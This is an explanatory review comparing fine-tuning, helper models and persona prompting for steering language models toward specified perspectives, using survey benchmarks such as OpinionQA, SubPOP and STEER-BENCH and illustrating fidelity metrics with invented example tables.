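# Training versus prompting for steering language models to specified perspectives

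## What is being compared when training is set against prompting?

Large language models are programs that continue text, and developers train most of them further to respond to questions and instructions. On a contested matter, a model's default answer may be closer to the views of one part of the public than to those of another. Steering means getting the model to answer from a specified perspective, which can be a value, a group's outlook, a culture or a described individual. Survey researchers want to use steering to pilot questions before paying for fieldwork, and developers want to use it to make one product serve people who disagree.

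There are two broad ways to steer a language model toward a perspective. One is to write the perspective into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The other is to train the model, or a second model that helps it, on suitable data. Studies comparing the two use "training" and "better" in several senses, so they can reach opposite conclusions because they tested different things.

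### Three aims

Steering is one of three aims that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out for AI systems that serve people with differing values:

- Overton pluralism: a response covers the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
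- Steerable pluralism: given a question and an attribute, such as a value or a culture, the model produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each possible answer as often as a reference population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer lays out the positions that people defend, which are to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions, or to keep current access. A steered answer coherently follows a given condition, such as that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Under the distributional aim, if residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, the model should choose them in those proportions.

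The steerable and distributional aims overlap when the perspective belongs to a group. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population still disagree among themselves. No single reply is correct for "a Democrat", but a researcher can check whether the model's spread of answers resembles the spread among Democrats, as most tests of steering to a group do. Steering to a value or to one described person needs a different check.

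### Prompts, fine-tuning and adapters

Persona prompting means describing a person or group in the prompt and telling the model to answer as they would. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used three forms that later studies have copied. The first includes an earlier survey question whose answer identifies the group, the second a short first-person biography, and the third an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. All three leave the model itself unchanged, so switching to another group only requires changing a few words in the prompt.

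Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that the answers in the dataset become more probable. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so researchers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the original ones fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

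### Four uses of training

Some researchers train one model per group. In *Population Fidelity*, for example, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) used answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to train a German and a Mexican adapter for each of several models. Users select a culture by loading its adapter. Every additional group needs its own data and training run.

Other researchers train a single model for all groups and still name the group in its prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with American opinion polls in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They describe the two methods as complementary, with prompt engineering improving the information the model receives and fine-tuning improving how the model uses it.

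A trained helper model supplies text to the main model without changing it. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the helpers are community models, which are small language models each trained on one community's writing. The large model that receives their text can be one whose weights are not public. Kaleido, a model trained to assess human values across situations, could also serve as a helper.

Finally, training can make a model follow its prompt more closely, whatever perspective the prompt contains. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models for what they call in-context steerability, the ability to use new information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise expect. Each training sequence describes a task or a person and then lists answers from that source. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. They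 then test the model on tasks from data sources not used in training.

Training and prompting are alternative ways to specify a group's perspective only when each group has its own model. Suh and colleagues' model and the Spectrum-tuned models both take a prompt, so if they perform better, training has made the prompt work better. If a helper improves results, it may be only because it wrote something more useful than a bare label.

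### Measuring how close the answers are

To compare a model with a group, researchers first need the model's distribution of answers. Santurkar and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. Other researchers sample many complete answers and count them, or ask the model directly to estimate the percentages, as in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026). Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the results as interchangeable.

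Suppose a group answers a question on a three-point scale, as shown in the top row below. The other rows show the answers of a model before steering, the same model after steering, and a second steered model. All the figures are invented.

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Top answer matches | Total variation | Normalised Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 60% | 30% | 10% | | | |
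| Model A, no steering | 20% | 60% | 20% | no | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Model A, steered | 90% | 10% | 0% | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model B, steered | 30% | 30% | 40% | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A test that compares only the most popular answers gives steered Model A a perfect score, because both the model and the group favour "agree". But only 60 per cent of the group agrees, while the model answers "agree" almost every time and so fails to represent the dissenters.

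Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For steered Model A, that is half of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3, so three answers in ten would have to change for the two sets to match. Model B has the same distance, but its error is worse because it moved 30 per cent of the answers from one end of the scale to the other.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, catches this by counting how far the answers have to move. Take running totals along the scale: 0.6 and 0.9 for the group, 0.9 and 1.0 for steered Model A. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. Dividing by the number of steps on the scale (two) puts the result between 0 and 1, here 0.2. This is the measure that da Silva and colleagues use. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the running totals of the two distributions up to the k-th of K ordered answers, the distance is

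$$W=\frac{|P_1-Q_1|+|P_2-Q_2|+\dots+|P_{K-1}-Q_{K-1}|}{K-1}.$$

Jensen-Shannon distance, a third common measure, compares each of the two distributions with their average and takes the square root of the mean divergence. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers. It also depends on the base of the logarithm. For steered Model A, it is about 0.33 with base 2 and 0.28 with natural logarithms. Some papers report the divergence before the square root, or one minus it, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

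None of these numbers shows by itself that steering worked. In a section headed "Movement Is Not Fidelity", Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how much closer steering brings a model to the group, by subtracting the steered model's distance from the unsteered model's. Model A moved 0.7 away from its default in total variation but ended up only 0.1 closer to the people it was meant to represent. A model can also match the overall average while misrepresenting each group. If two equally large groups support a proposal at 80 and 20 per cent, a model that swaps the two figures matches the overall 50 per cent exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group.

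### Where persona prompts fall short

Work by Santurkar and colleagues did much to motivate the search for alternatives to prompting. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, and tried to steer nine models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. For each question, they counted only whichever of three prompt forms brought the model closest to the group. This favours prompting, because a user would not know which form to pick. Most models moved closer to the groups, but the gains were modest, and models that had represented some groups better than others still did so afterwards. The models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

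Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far prompts can push a model. They listed statements in the prompt as principles ("It's important to do a thorough job in your work") and asked the model whether it would say various other statements on the same trait. Their index, which runs from -1 to 1, shows how much closer the model came to answering every question in the intended direction, as a fraction of the span between the two extremes. Across 32 traits and six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, a single statement raised the average index in the positive direction by 0.05 to 0.24. Steering in the negative direction usually worked better.

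Part of that asymmetry follows from how the index is calculated. A model that already gives nearly all the agreeable answers has little room to become more agreeable, so its index must stay near zero however well it follows the prompt. Miehling and colleagues name such skewed baselines as one of two causes of limited steerability, along with uneven responses to steering in different directions. The benchmark measures movement towards an extreme without comparing the model to any human group, so it cannot show whether the model represents a perspective accurately or exaggerates it.

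Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) centre *Demographic Prompting at Scale* on the comparison with people. They took five collections of human judgements (on toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion) that record who gave each one, and asked five open models how a person with given attributes would rate each text. They tested every combination of attributes, from a single attribute to the full set. Their main score was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which gives partial credit for near misses.

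Agreement with people was mostly highest when the prompt included one to three attributes, and the full description never gave the best result. Often, none of the descriptions helped. On politeness, four of the five models agreed best with people when the prompt mentioned no demographics, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. Descriptions helped the most models on toxicity, where four of the five improved on their score without demographics. Qwen rose from 0.157 to 0.294 when the prompt included age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion, but that is the best of 255 possible combinations, so some of the gain may be luck. The models were also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues caution that larger ones may react differently.

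Other work supports this. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), personas brought two model families closer to human answers and took four, including GPT, further away, and this inconsistency persisted across five prompt formats. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with a Korean survey and found an average gap of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On one question about climate strategy, personas moved the model's answers closer to the survey result but overshot it. The model chose the first option in 1 per cent of its answers without a persona and 97 per cent with full personas, compared with 70 per cent of the people surveyed.

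I would not conclude from this that prompting is useless.

 

All these results come from models steered only by prompts, so they show that persona prompts often fail to match the specified perspective, but not whether training would have come closer.

### What a fair comparison needs

Training and prompting should be compared on the same base model. Using the same question-style prompt and no training, Suh and colleagues measured an error on OpinionQA of 0.173 with Llama 2 7B and 0.138 with Llama 3 70B. If a study fine-tuned one model and prompted another, readers could mistake a difference like this for an effect of training. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) avoids this problem by running both methods on each model.

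Training and prompting should also be compared using the same information. A model fine-tuned on polls learns from a group's answers to thousands of questions, while a bare persona prompt contains only the group's name. If the fine-tuned model does better, the extra data may explain why. Suh and colleagues reduced this difference in information by adding a prompt with the group's answers to the five most similar training questions, but that is still far fewer than the 3,229 questions in their training set.

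A fair comparison needs a good prompt. On Llama 3 70B, Suh and colleagues' question-style prompt had an error of 0.138, while their "answer as if" prompt had an error of 0.209, worse than the 0.178 from spreading the answers evenly over all options. Almost any training would look impressive against the weaker prompt. Prompts with little detail also favor training. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated speakers in civic meetings, found that models without fine-tuning need detailed persona descriptions, whereas fine-tuned models keep to the persona with much simpler prompts. When testing Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompt templates on the ordinary instruction-trained models and reported the best result.

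Lastly, both methods should be judged against answers from people in the group. Synthetic profiles like those in the PERSONA testbed can show whether a model responds to a description, but Wu and Bodhwani note that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares personalised fine-tuning with prompting, ran a trial with human users and had simulated users rank the same conversations, so that the simulated rankings could be checked against the human ones. Human answers also vary from sample to sample. When Suh and colleagues compared a fresh sample of a poll's respondents with the full set, the distance was 0.031 on OpinionQA, and no method can sensibly aim below that.

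## Do trained value models and community models steer better than a prompt?

Kaleido is a small model trained to judge how values bear on a situation. It does this about as well as a prompted GPT-4, but its developers did not use it to steer another model. Modular Pluralism, which adds six small community models to a larger one, steered better than simple prompts in its developers' tests but usually did worse in another team's later tests.

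### Kaleido

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) began *Value Kaleidoscope* by building a dataset, ValuePrism, from 31,000 short situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of a moral-judgement model. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties at stake, labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either, and explained why. This produced 218,000 entries. Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of the dataset. All three judged the entry good in 91 per cent of cases, and all three agreed with its support-or-oppose label in 87 per cent.

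Sorensen and colleagues then trained Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on four tasks:

- Generation: name a value, right or duty that matters in a situation.
- Relevance: judge whether a given value matters there.
- Valence: judge whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either.
- Explanation: write a sentence on how the value relates to the action.

To list the values in a new situation, the system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates, which leaves about eight.

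People compared these lists with GPT-4's on 200 situations. They preferred the largest Kaleido model, with 11 billion parameters, 58.3 per cent of the time, and the smallest, with 60 million, 32.0 per cent of the time. The large model's lead depends on filtering as well as training. Of two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, the one with the filtering steps won 55.5 per cent of comparisons, and the one that wrote its whole list in one go won 42.5 per cent. Longer lists also helped. GPT-4 listed seven items on average, and the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose to 58.0 per cent when it listed eleven.

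People agreed with 92.6 per cent of the valence labels from the 11-billion-parameter Kaleido model and 93.1 per cent of GPT-4's. Because Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's answers, this shows that a smaller, open model can label valence about as well as GPT-4, but not that training gives it information about values that GPT-4 lacked.

Kaleido's relevance scores are weaker. Its training used the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation as positive examples and values from other situations as negative examples, so it learned to predict what GPT-4 would list. When 18 people rated each of 700 entries, Kaleido's scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, with the share of people who found the entry relevant.

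These scores matter because they are the weights in a rule that turns the list into a verdict on an action $a$:

$$V(a)=\sum_{v} R(v\mid a)\times V(v\mid a)$$

Here $v$ runs over the listed values, rights and duties, and $R(v\mid a)$ and $V(v\mid a)$ are the relevance and valence of each. A user can steer the verdict by setting the weight of an unwanted value to zero.

In one published example, "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido's output included personal enjoyment in favour, and professionalism and financial well-being against. The table below counts support as +1 and opposition as -1, and its relevance scores are invented.

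| Value | Relevance | Valence | Contribution | Professionalism set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal enjoyment | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Professionalism | 0.8 | -1 | -0.8 | 0 |
| Financial well-being | 0.6 | -1 | -0.6 | -0.6 |
| Verdict | | | -0.5 | +0.3 |

The verdict flips and the user can see exactly why, which is hard to achieve with a prompt. But Kaleido's actual list for this situation also included duties to maintain a professional relationship with the boss and to uphold company policies. Someone who doesn't care about professionalism would have to find and remove those too.

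Kaleido produces lists of values, scores and short explanations, so a second model would have to turn the chosen values into a steered answer. Sorensen and colleagues tested the rule, without any user's weights, on four collections of moral judgements. It scored between 1 and 26 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. Because this tested general moral verdicts, it does not show that an edited list gives the verdict of people who hold the remaining values.

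### Modular Pluralism

The community models in *Modular Pluralism* do write text for a larger model to use. Its developers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning writing, with separate copies for news and social media. To steer the main model, the system works in three steps:

1. Each community model writes a comment on the question.
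2. The main model reads the six comments and picks the one that best reflects the requested attribute.
3. The main model answers the question with the attribute and the chosen comment in its prompt.

For Overton pluralism, the main model instead summarises all six comments in one answer. For distributional pluralism, it produces a separate distribution of answers after reading each comment, and the system takes a weighted average of these distributions.

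The developers tested steering in two ways. On OpinionQA, the main model had to choose the answer most common in a demographic group. On situations from ValuePrism, it had to say whether a given value supports or opposes the action or could do either. These are the results for the post-trained version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), in per cent:

| | OpinionQA, accuracy | Values, three labels, balanced accuracy | Values, two labels, accuracy |
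|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 53.1 | 53.9 | 84.0 |
| Instruction to reflect diverse views | 48.9 | 55.5 | 85.1 |
| Routing to one community model | 46.0 | 45.4 | 69.0 |
| Full method | 56.4 | 68.7 | 85.5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each label, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common label. The two-label test leaves out the cases labelled "either".

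The full method came first in every column, but the prompt it beat, "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives", was poorly suited to steering because it asks for something close to Overton pluralism. On OpinionQA, the prompted model was also told which group it belonged to, so it had conflicting instructions. The full method included the same line about the group, but the description of the plain and routing baselines does not mention it. If the plain model was not told the group, its score of 53.1 per cent reflects only its default answers. No baseline named the group and asked for its answer without also asking for diverse perspectives, so the 7.5-point lead over prompting probably overstates what the community models add.

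GPT-4 wrote the labels for the values test, so a model scores well by agreeing with GPT-4. With three labels, the full method led the instruction by 13.2 points in balanced accuracy. With two labels, it led by 3.6 points in balanced accuracy and 0.4 points in accuracy. Most of the gain therefore depends on recognising the cases that GPT-4 labelled as ambiguous. A model can also answer these questions without adopting the value, because it only has to identify how a value such as honesty applies to a lie.

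With routing, the main model used the same trained community models but did worse than with no helper. Routing has the main model choose a community model from a short description and then read its comment. In the full method, it reads all six comments before choosing. Fine-tuning on a community's writing is clearly not enough, because the main model also needs a comment that suits the question and the requested perspective.

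Still, the community models' training data made a difference. Replacing them with models trained on descriptions of cultures from different continents cut ChatGPT's accuracy on the three-label values test from 73.0 to 60.5 per cent, about the same as the plain model's 60.0. Using both sets together raised it to 78.3. On OpinionQA, the largest gain over the plain model was for political party (45.7 to 54.0 per cent), which fits the community models' training on partisan text. But accuracy also rose from 53.1 to 58.6 per cent for sex, on which these community models had no special training.

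The tests lack a control that uses an ordinary Mistral-7B prompted to comment from the left, the centre or the right. Without it, they cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of giving the main model six extra comments to choose from.

The method also depends on a main model that follows instructions well. On the three-label values test, the method had the highest balanced accuracy with all five post-trained models. With base models, which have had no post-training, it came second to routing with Llama 3 8B and last with Gemma 7B.

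### The same helpers on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) reused the community models on health questions selected from opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and ValuePrism. It tested eight main models, each in a base and a post-trained version. Its steering prompt suited the task better because it told the model to reflect "the specified value, right, or duty".

In Shetty and colleagues' detailed results, prompting beat Modular Pluralism for four of the eight post-trained models on questions about values and for six on opinion questions. The plain model beat it for five on values questions and for all eight on opinion questions. These results contradict their statement that prompted and plain models took the top two places in steering for every model.

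On the values questions, prompting won on four models and lost on four, but its wins were much larger than its losses. It won by 14 to 26 points on Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and two Qwen models, and lost by 1 to 8 points on Gemma 7B and three Llama 2 models. Those Llama 2 models scored below 35 per cent without help. The community models helped main models that could hardly do the task but hindered more capable ones.

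Prompting achieved higher Overton coverage (the share of relevant values that an answer mentions) than Modular Pluralism for all eight post-trained models and six of the eight base models, although the paper's text claims all eight. Longer answers may explain some of this lead. The scoring model checks an answer sentence by sentence, so longer answers have more chances to match a value, and ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences when prompted but 5.2 with Modular Pluralism.

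Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trained the community models on health, which may partly explain the gaps in coverage. When the situation was donating one's only remaining kidney, none of the six comments mentioned autonomy or religious belief, and neither did the final answer.

I find the reply less convincing for steering. If the community models' ignorance of health were the main cause of the lower scores, routing, which uses a single community model, should have suffered as well. But ChatGPT with routing scored 45.5 per cent on the original values questions and 44.9 per cent on the health ones, while the full method fell from 73.0 to 47.0 per cent. The three smaller Llama models show the same pattern. Their routing scores moved by a point or less, and their full-method scores fell by 13 to 21 points.

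It seems more likely that the two teams ran the full method differently, and another result supports this. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) reran Modular Pluralism with Llama 2 13B on part of its original, general data and measured a steering accuracy of 34.5 per cent. The developers had reported 52.2 per cent on values and 50.8 per cent on OpinionQA for the post-trained version of that model. The rerun covered only the first 1,000 cases, which may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the original gains.

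Shetty and colleagues also ran something close to the missing control, though only for coverage. They replaced the community models with ordinary Mistral-7B models prompted with health-related roles, such as a patient or a community health worker. Comments from six such roles covered 44.2 per cent of the relevant values, slightly less than the 47.8 per cent covered by the six fine-tuned models. Comments from ten roles covered 49.4 per cent, slightly more than the six fine-tuned models.

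### Generated roles and changed activations

Zhong and colleagues' method, EthosAgents, uses prompted roles and doesn't require fine-tuning any of its models. For each question, one model invents six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. A second model writes a comment as each persona, and the main model picks one comment and answers, as in Modular Pluralism.

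Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, change the helper's activations instead, the numbers it computes while processing text. They start with pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on a value. A small classifier learns to tell the two stances apart from the activations, which gives a direction $d$ for that value. While the helper writes its comment, the method replaces each activation vector $h$ in the middle layers with

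$$h' = h + \varepsilon d,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest amount that makes the classifier confident that the value is present. The system does this separately for the six most relevant of 31 values, and the main model uses the comment that fits the request best. Zheng and colleagues call the method training-free because the language model's weights stay fixed, although the classifiers do need training.

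Neither paper includes a prompting baseline, but both took their scores for the plain models and Modular Pluralism from Shetty and colleagues, so the prompted scores from that study can be included in the same comparison. The table shows the percentage accuracy of post-trained main models on the health questions about values. The VISPA scores use Llama 3 8B as the helper.

| Main model | Plain | Steering prompt | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
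|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.8 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 68.2 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7 | 63.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 63.9 |
| ChatGPT | 65.6 | 69.8 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 68.7 |

Adding the opinion questions gives 14 comparisons for each pair of methods. EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism in 11 of them, so generated roles steered at least as well as the fine-tuned community models. But EthosAgents also lost to the plain model in 11. VISPA beat the plain model in seven comparisons and the steering prompt in five.

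Zhong and colleagues give higher steering scores for EthosAgents in their main text, including 64.8 per cent for ChatGPT, but their detailed results show 48.0 per cent on values and 49.9 per cent on opinions. The opinion score rose to 74.0 per cent when DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the comments, though ChatGPT may have just been repeating the stronger model's answer.

The wording of the helper's prompt also mattered. Zheng and colleagues switched from asking the helper a multiple-choice question to asking it for an open comment on how the value applied. Accuracy on the values questions improved in all 14 combinations of main model and helper they tried, by up to 13 points. A 13-point gain is as large as many of the differences between methods in the table, and the older methods did not get the same tuning.

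Zheng and colleagues also tested two newer main models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. The plain model beat Modular Pluralism in all four comparisons and VISPA in three of them. Plain Gemma 3 scored 72.5 per cent on the values questions, against 63.1 per cent with VISPA and 46.2 per cent with Modular Pluralism. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to newer models being easier to steer without help.

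## Does fine-tuning reproduce a group's answers better than a persona prompt?

Fine-tuned models usually match a group's answers to single survey questions more closely than prompted models do. Their advantage is largest when the training data are poll results. It shrinks or reverses when researchers check how answers to different questions relate to each other, or when the prompt contains examples of the group's views on the same topic.

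### Training on the whole spread of answers

While community models learn from what people write, Suh and colleagues trained models directly on how people answer polls. Their dataset, SubPOP, combines questions from Pew polls with the answers of 22 American groups, defined by traits such as region, education, party and religion. In each training example, the prompt names a group and asks a question, and the target is the share of the group that chose each answer.

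Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's shares $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The training loss is zero when the model's distribution of answers matches the group's. It grows without limit as the model's probability of giving an answer that some people chose approaches zero. Suppose 10 per cent of a group disagrees with a proposal and the model almost never answers "disagree". The model's Wasserstein distance from the group may still be small, but its training loss will be very large. The loss therefore discourages the exaggeration that persona prompts often produce.

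How much fine-tuning helps depends heavily on the training target. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only the most popular answer in each group, its Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 it achieved with a prompt and no training. Training on the share of the group that chose each answer cut the distance to 0.106.

The table compares fine-tuning with the best prompt for each model. OpinionQA comes from Pew polls outside the training set, some on new topics. The other test uses 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

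| Base model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 46 per cent against the best baselines. However, their figures, shown above, give a reduction of 32 to 40 per cent, and of 34 to 42 per cent on the General Social Survey. The baselines were the three prompt forms from Santurkar and colleagues, a prompt with the group's answers to five similar questions, and Modular Pluralism, which did worse than spreading the answers evenly across the options.

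The gain varied by topic. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a poll about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on a poll about guns, which were not the main topic of any training poll. More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave the three smaller models 72 to 78 per cent of the full improvement.

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning has little to do with learning a group's opinions. When prompted, the chat version of Llama 2 7B put most of its probability on one letter, such as "A", so its distance on OpinionQA was 0.308, worse than the 0.178 for an even spread across the options. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.109, both by correcting this bias toward one letter and by teaching the model about opinions.

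### Does the trained model use the group's name?

After training, the prompt still names the group, in the same question-style form given to the untrained model. But a model could improve while ignoring the name, by learning how Americans in general answer polls. To check, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the output with the real answers of another. People's answers differ more as the gap in their education widens. Unlike the untrained model, the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data covered only two.

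The benefit also extended to groups left out of training. Suh and colleagues found that training closed, on average, 46.7 per cent of the gap between the prompted model's answers and those of a fresh sample of respondents for the 22 training groups, and 43.1 per cent for the others. The similar result is less surprising because the groups overlap. People over 65 were not a training group, for example, but they are also men or women, and many are Democrats or Republicans. The smallest gain, 27.5 per cent, was for people whose race the survey recorded as "other".

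The baselines do not include a model that gives the national average for every group, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from information about particular groups.

### Answers that match singly but do not fit together

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares training with persona prompting on the same base model, Phi-3 Mini. The trained models come from OpinionGPT, a set of adapters each trained on Reddit forums for one group, such as AskAGerman or AskConservatives, and their prompt does not name the group. The persona prompt tells the base model to answer as, for instance, someone born and raised in Germany. Williams and colleagues collected 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups.

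The adapters came closer than the prompts to the survey's answers for eight of the ten groups, but the difference was small. Averaged over gender, age, region and politics, the distance was 0.198 for the adapters and 0.219 for the prompts. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, had about as large an effect. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 cut the prompted model's distance from 0.235 to 0.213.

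Prompted answers varied less than those of real people, while the adapters' answers often varied more. A persona prompt pushes every sample towards the same typical German, whereas an adapter trained on a forum learns from many people who disagree. Some of the adapters' extra variety may be noise, since 5.5 to 14.4 per cent of their answers, depending on the group, matched none of the options, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 per cent for prompts.

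The model gave the same answer every time for 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question with prompts, and for 25 with adapters. Williams and colleagues attribute such collapses to the persona prompt, but the unsteered model collapsed on 10 of the 193 questions, about the same rate as with prompts. It seems the model already had this problem and the prompt didn't fix it.

Williams and colleagues then checked whether the models' answers to different questions were related as they are in real surveys. For example, groups that care more about religion may also care more about obedience in children. A model can be nearly right on both questions and still fail to reproduce this link. In this invented example, with average answers on a scale from 0 to 1, both models match the survey exactly on religion.

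| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average error on obedience | Correlation with religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, religion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | | |
| Survey, obedience | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | | +1 |
| Model X, obedience | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 | -1 |
| Model Y, obedience | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 | +1 |

Model X is closer to the survey on the single question, but it reverses the order of the groups. Model Y has a larger error, but it is the same for every group, so the differences between groups are preserved.

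For every pair of questions, Williams and colleagues calculated the correlation between the groups' average answers. They then measured how well the pattern of correlations in the simulated answers matched the pattern in the survey:

| | Between questions | Between 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Adapters | 0.090 | -0.018 |
| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.999 | 0.997 |

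Prompting did better on both measures, but neither method came close to the survey. The adapters did slightly better on another measure, the typical size of the error in each correlation between questions (0.638, against 0.679 for prompts).

Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, while prompted answers for all groups come from one model. This would fit the invented example. An error shared by all groups doesn't change their order, as with Model Y, but errors that differ by group can change it, as with Model X.

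This is a narrow test of fine-tuning. Each correlation rests on only ten averages, from groups that overlap. The adapters also learned from Reddit posts, not survey answers, and some were a poor match for their target. For example, the liberal adapter learned from a forum with a largely American outlook, but its answers were compared with those of left-leaning people around the world.

The correlations also compare groups, so they do not show whether one simulated person gives coherent answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning a model on complete questionnaires, so that it predicts each answer from the person's earlier ones. This captured the links between answers better than training on single questions did, but it usually matched the answers to individual questions less accurately, so the paper combines a model of each kind. *Latent-Predisposition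 Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and further training only partly fixed this.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the training data

In the SubPOP and OpinionGPT comparisons, training supplied far more information about each group than the prompts did. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison more equal by using the same examples for training and prompting. It covers 30 pairs of opposed Reddit forums, such as Parenting and childfree. GPT-4o read comments from both forums on each shared topic, with the forum names hidden. It then wrote open questions with each side's answer as the examples, and multiple-choice questions for the test.

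In the prompted setting, the model saw 12 of the community's examples on the same topic as the test question. In the trained setting, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on all the community's examples, plus some on topics that only that community discusses. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched GPT-4o's, for the three models with published scores in both settings.

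| Model | No steering | Community's name only | 12 examples on other topics | 12 examples on the same topic | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.7 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 33.0 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 37.7 |

Prompting with same-topic examples beat fine-tuning by 4 to 5 points on the two larger models. Fine-tuning won on the smallest, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that small models benefit more from training. But both methods made that model perform worse than it did with no steering. In Chen and colleagues' tests of two other Qwen models, prompting did better on the one with 3 billion parameters, and the two methods were about level on the one with 7 billion.

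The detailed results list the 55.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B as its score with both the examples and the community's name. For the examples alone, the paper gives 43.2 per cent in one place and 54.9 in another. The higher figure is probably right, since the model scored above 43.2 per cent in all 19 subject areas.

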